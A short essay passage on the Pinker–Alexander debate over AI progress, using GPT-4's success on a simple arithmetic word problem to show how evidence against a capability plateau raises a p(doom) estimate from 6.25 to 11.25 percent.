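Pinker wrote in his first letter that bets should be about "verifiable predictions", which rules out extinction but not the claims on which a p(doom) rests. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalls one such claim from 2022, when language models failed at problems such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome these failures and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 then solved the trophy problem easily. Results like this count against a technical plateau. If they led the moderate optimist to cut the chance of a plateau from 50 to 10 percent and leave the other three stories at 50, p(doom) would rise from 6.25 to 11.25 percent.
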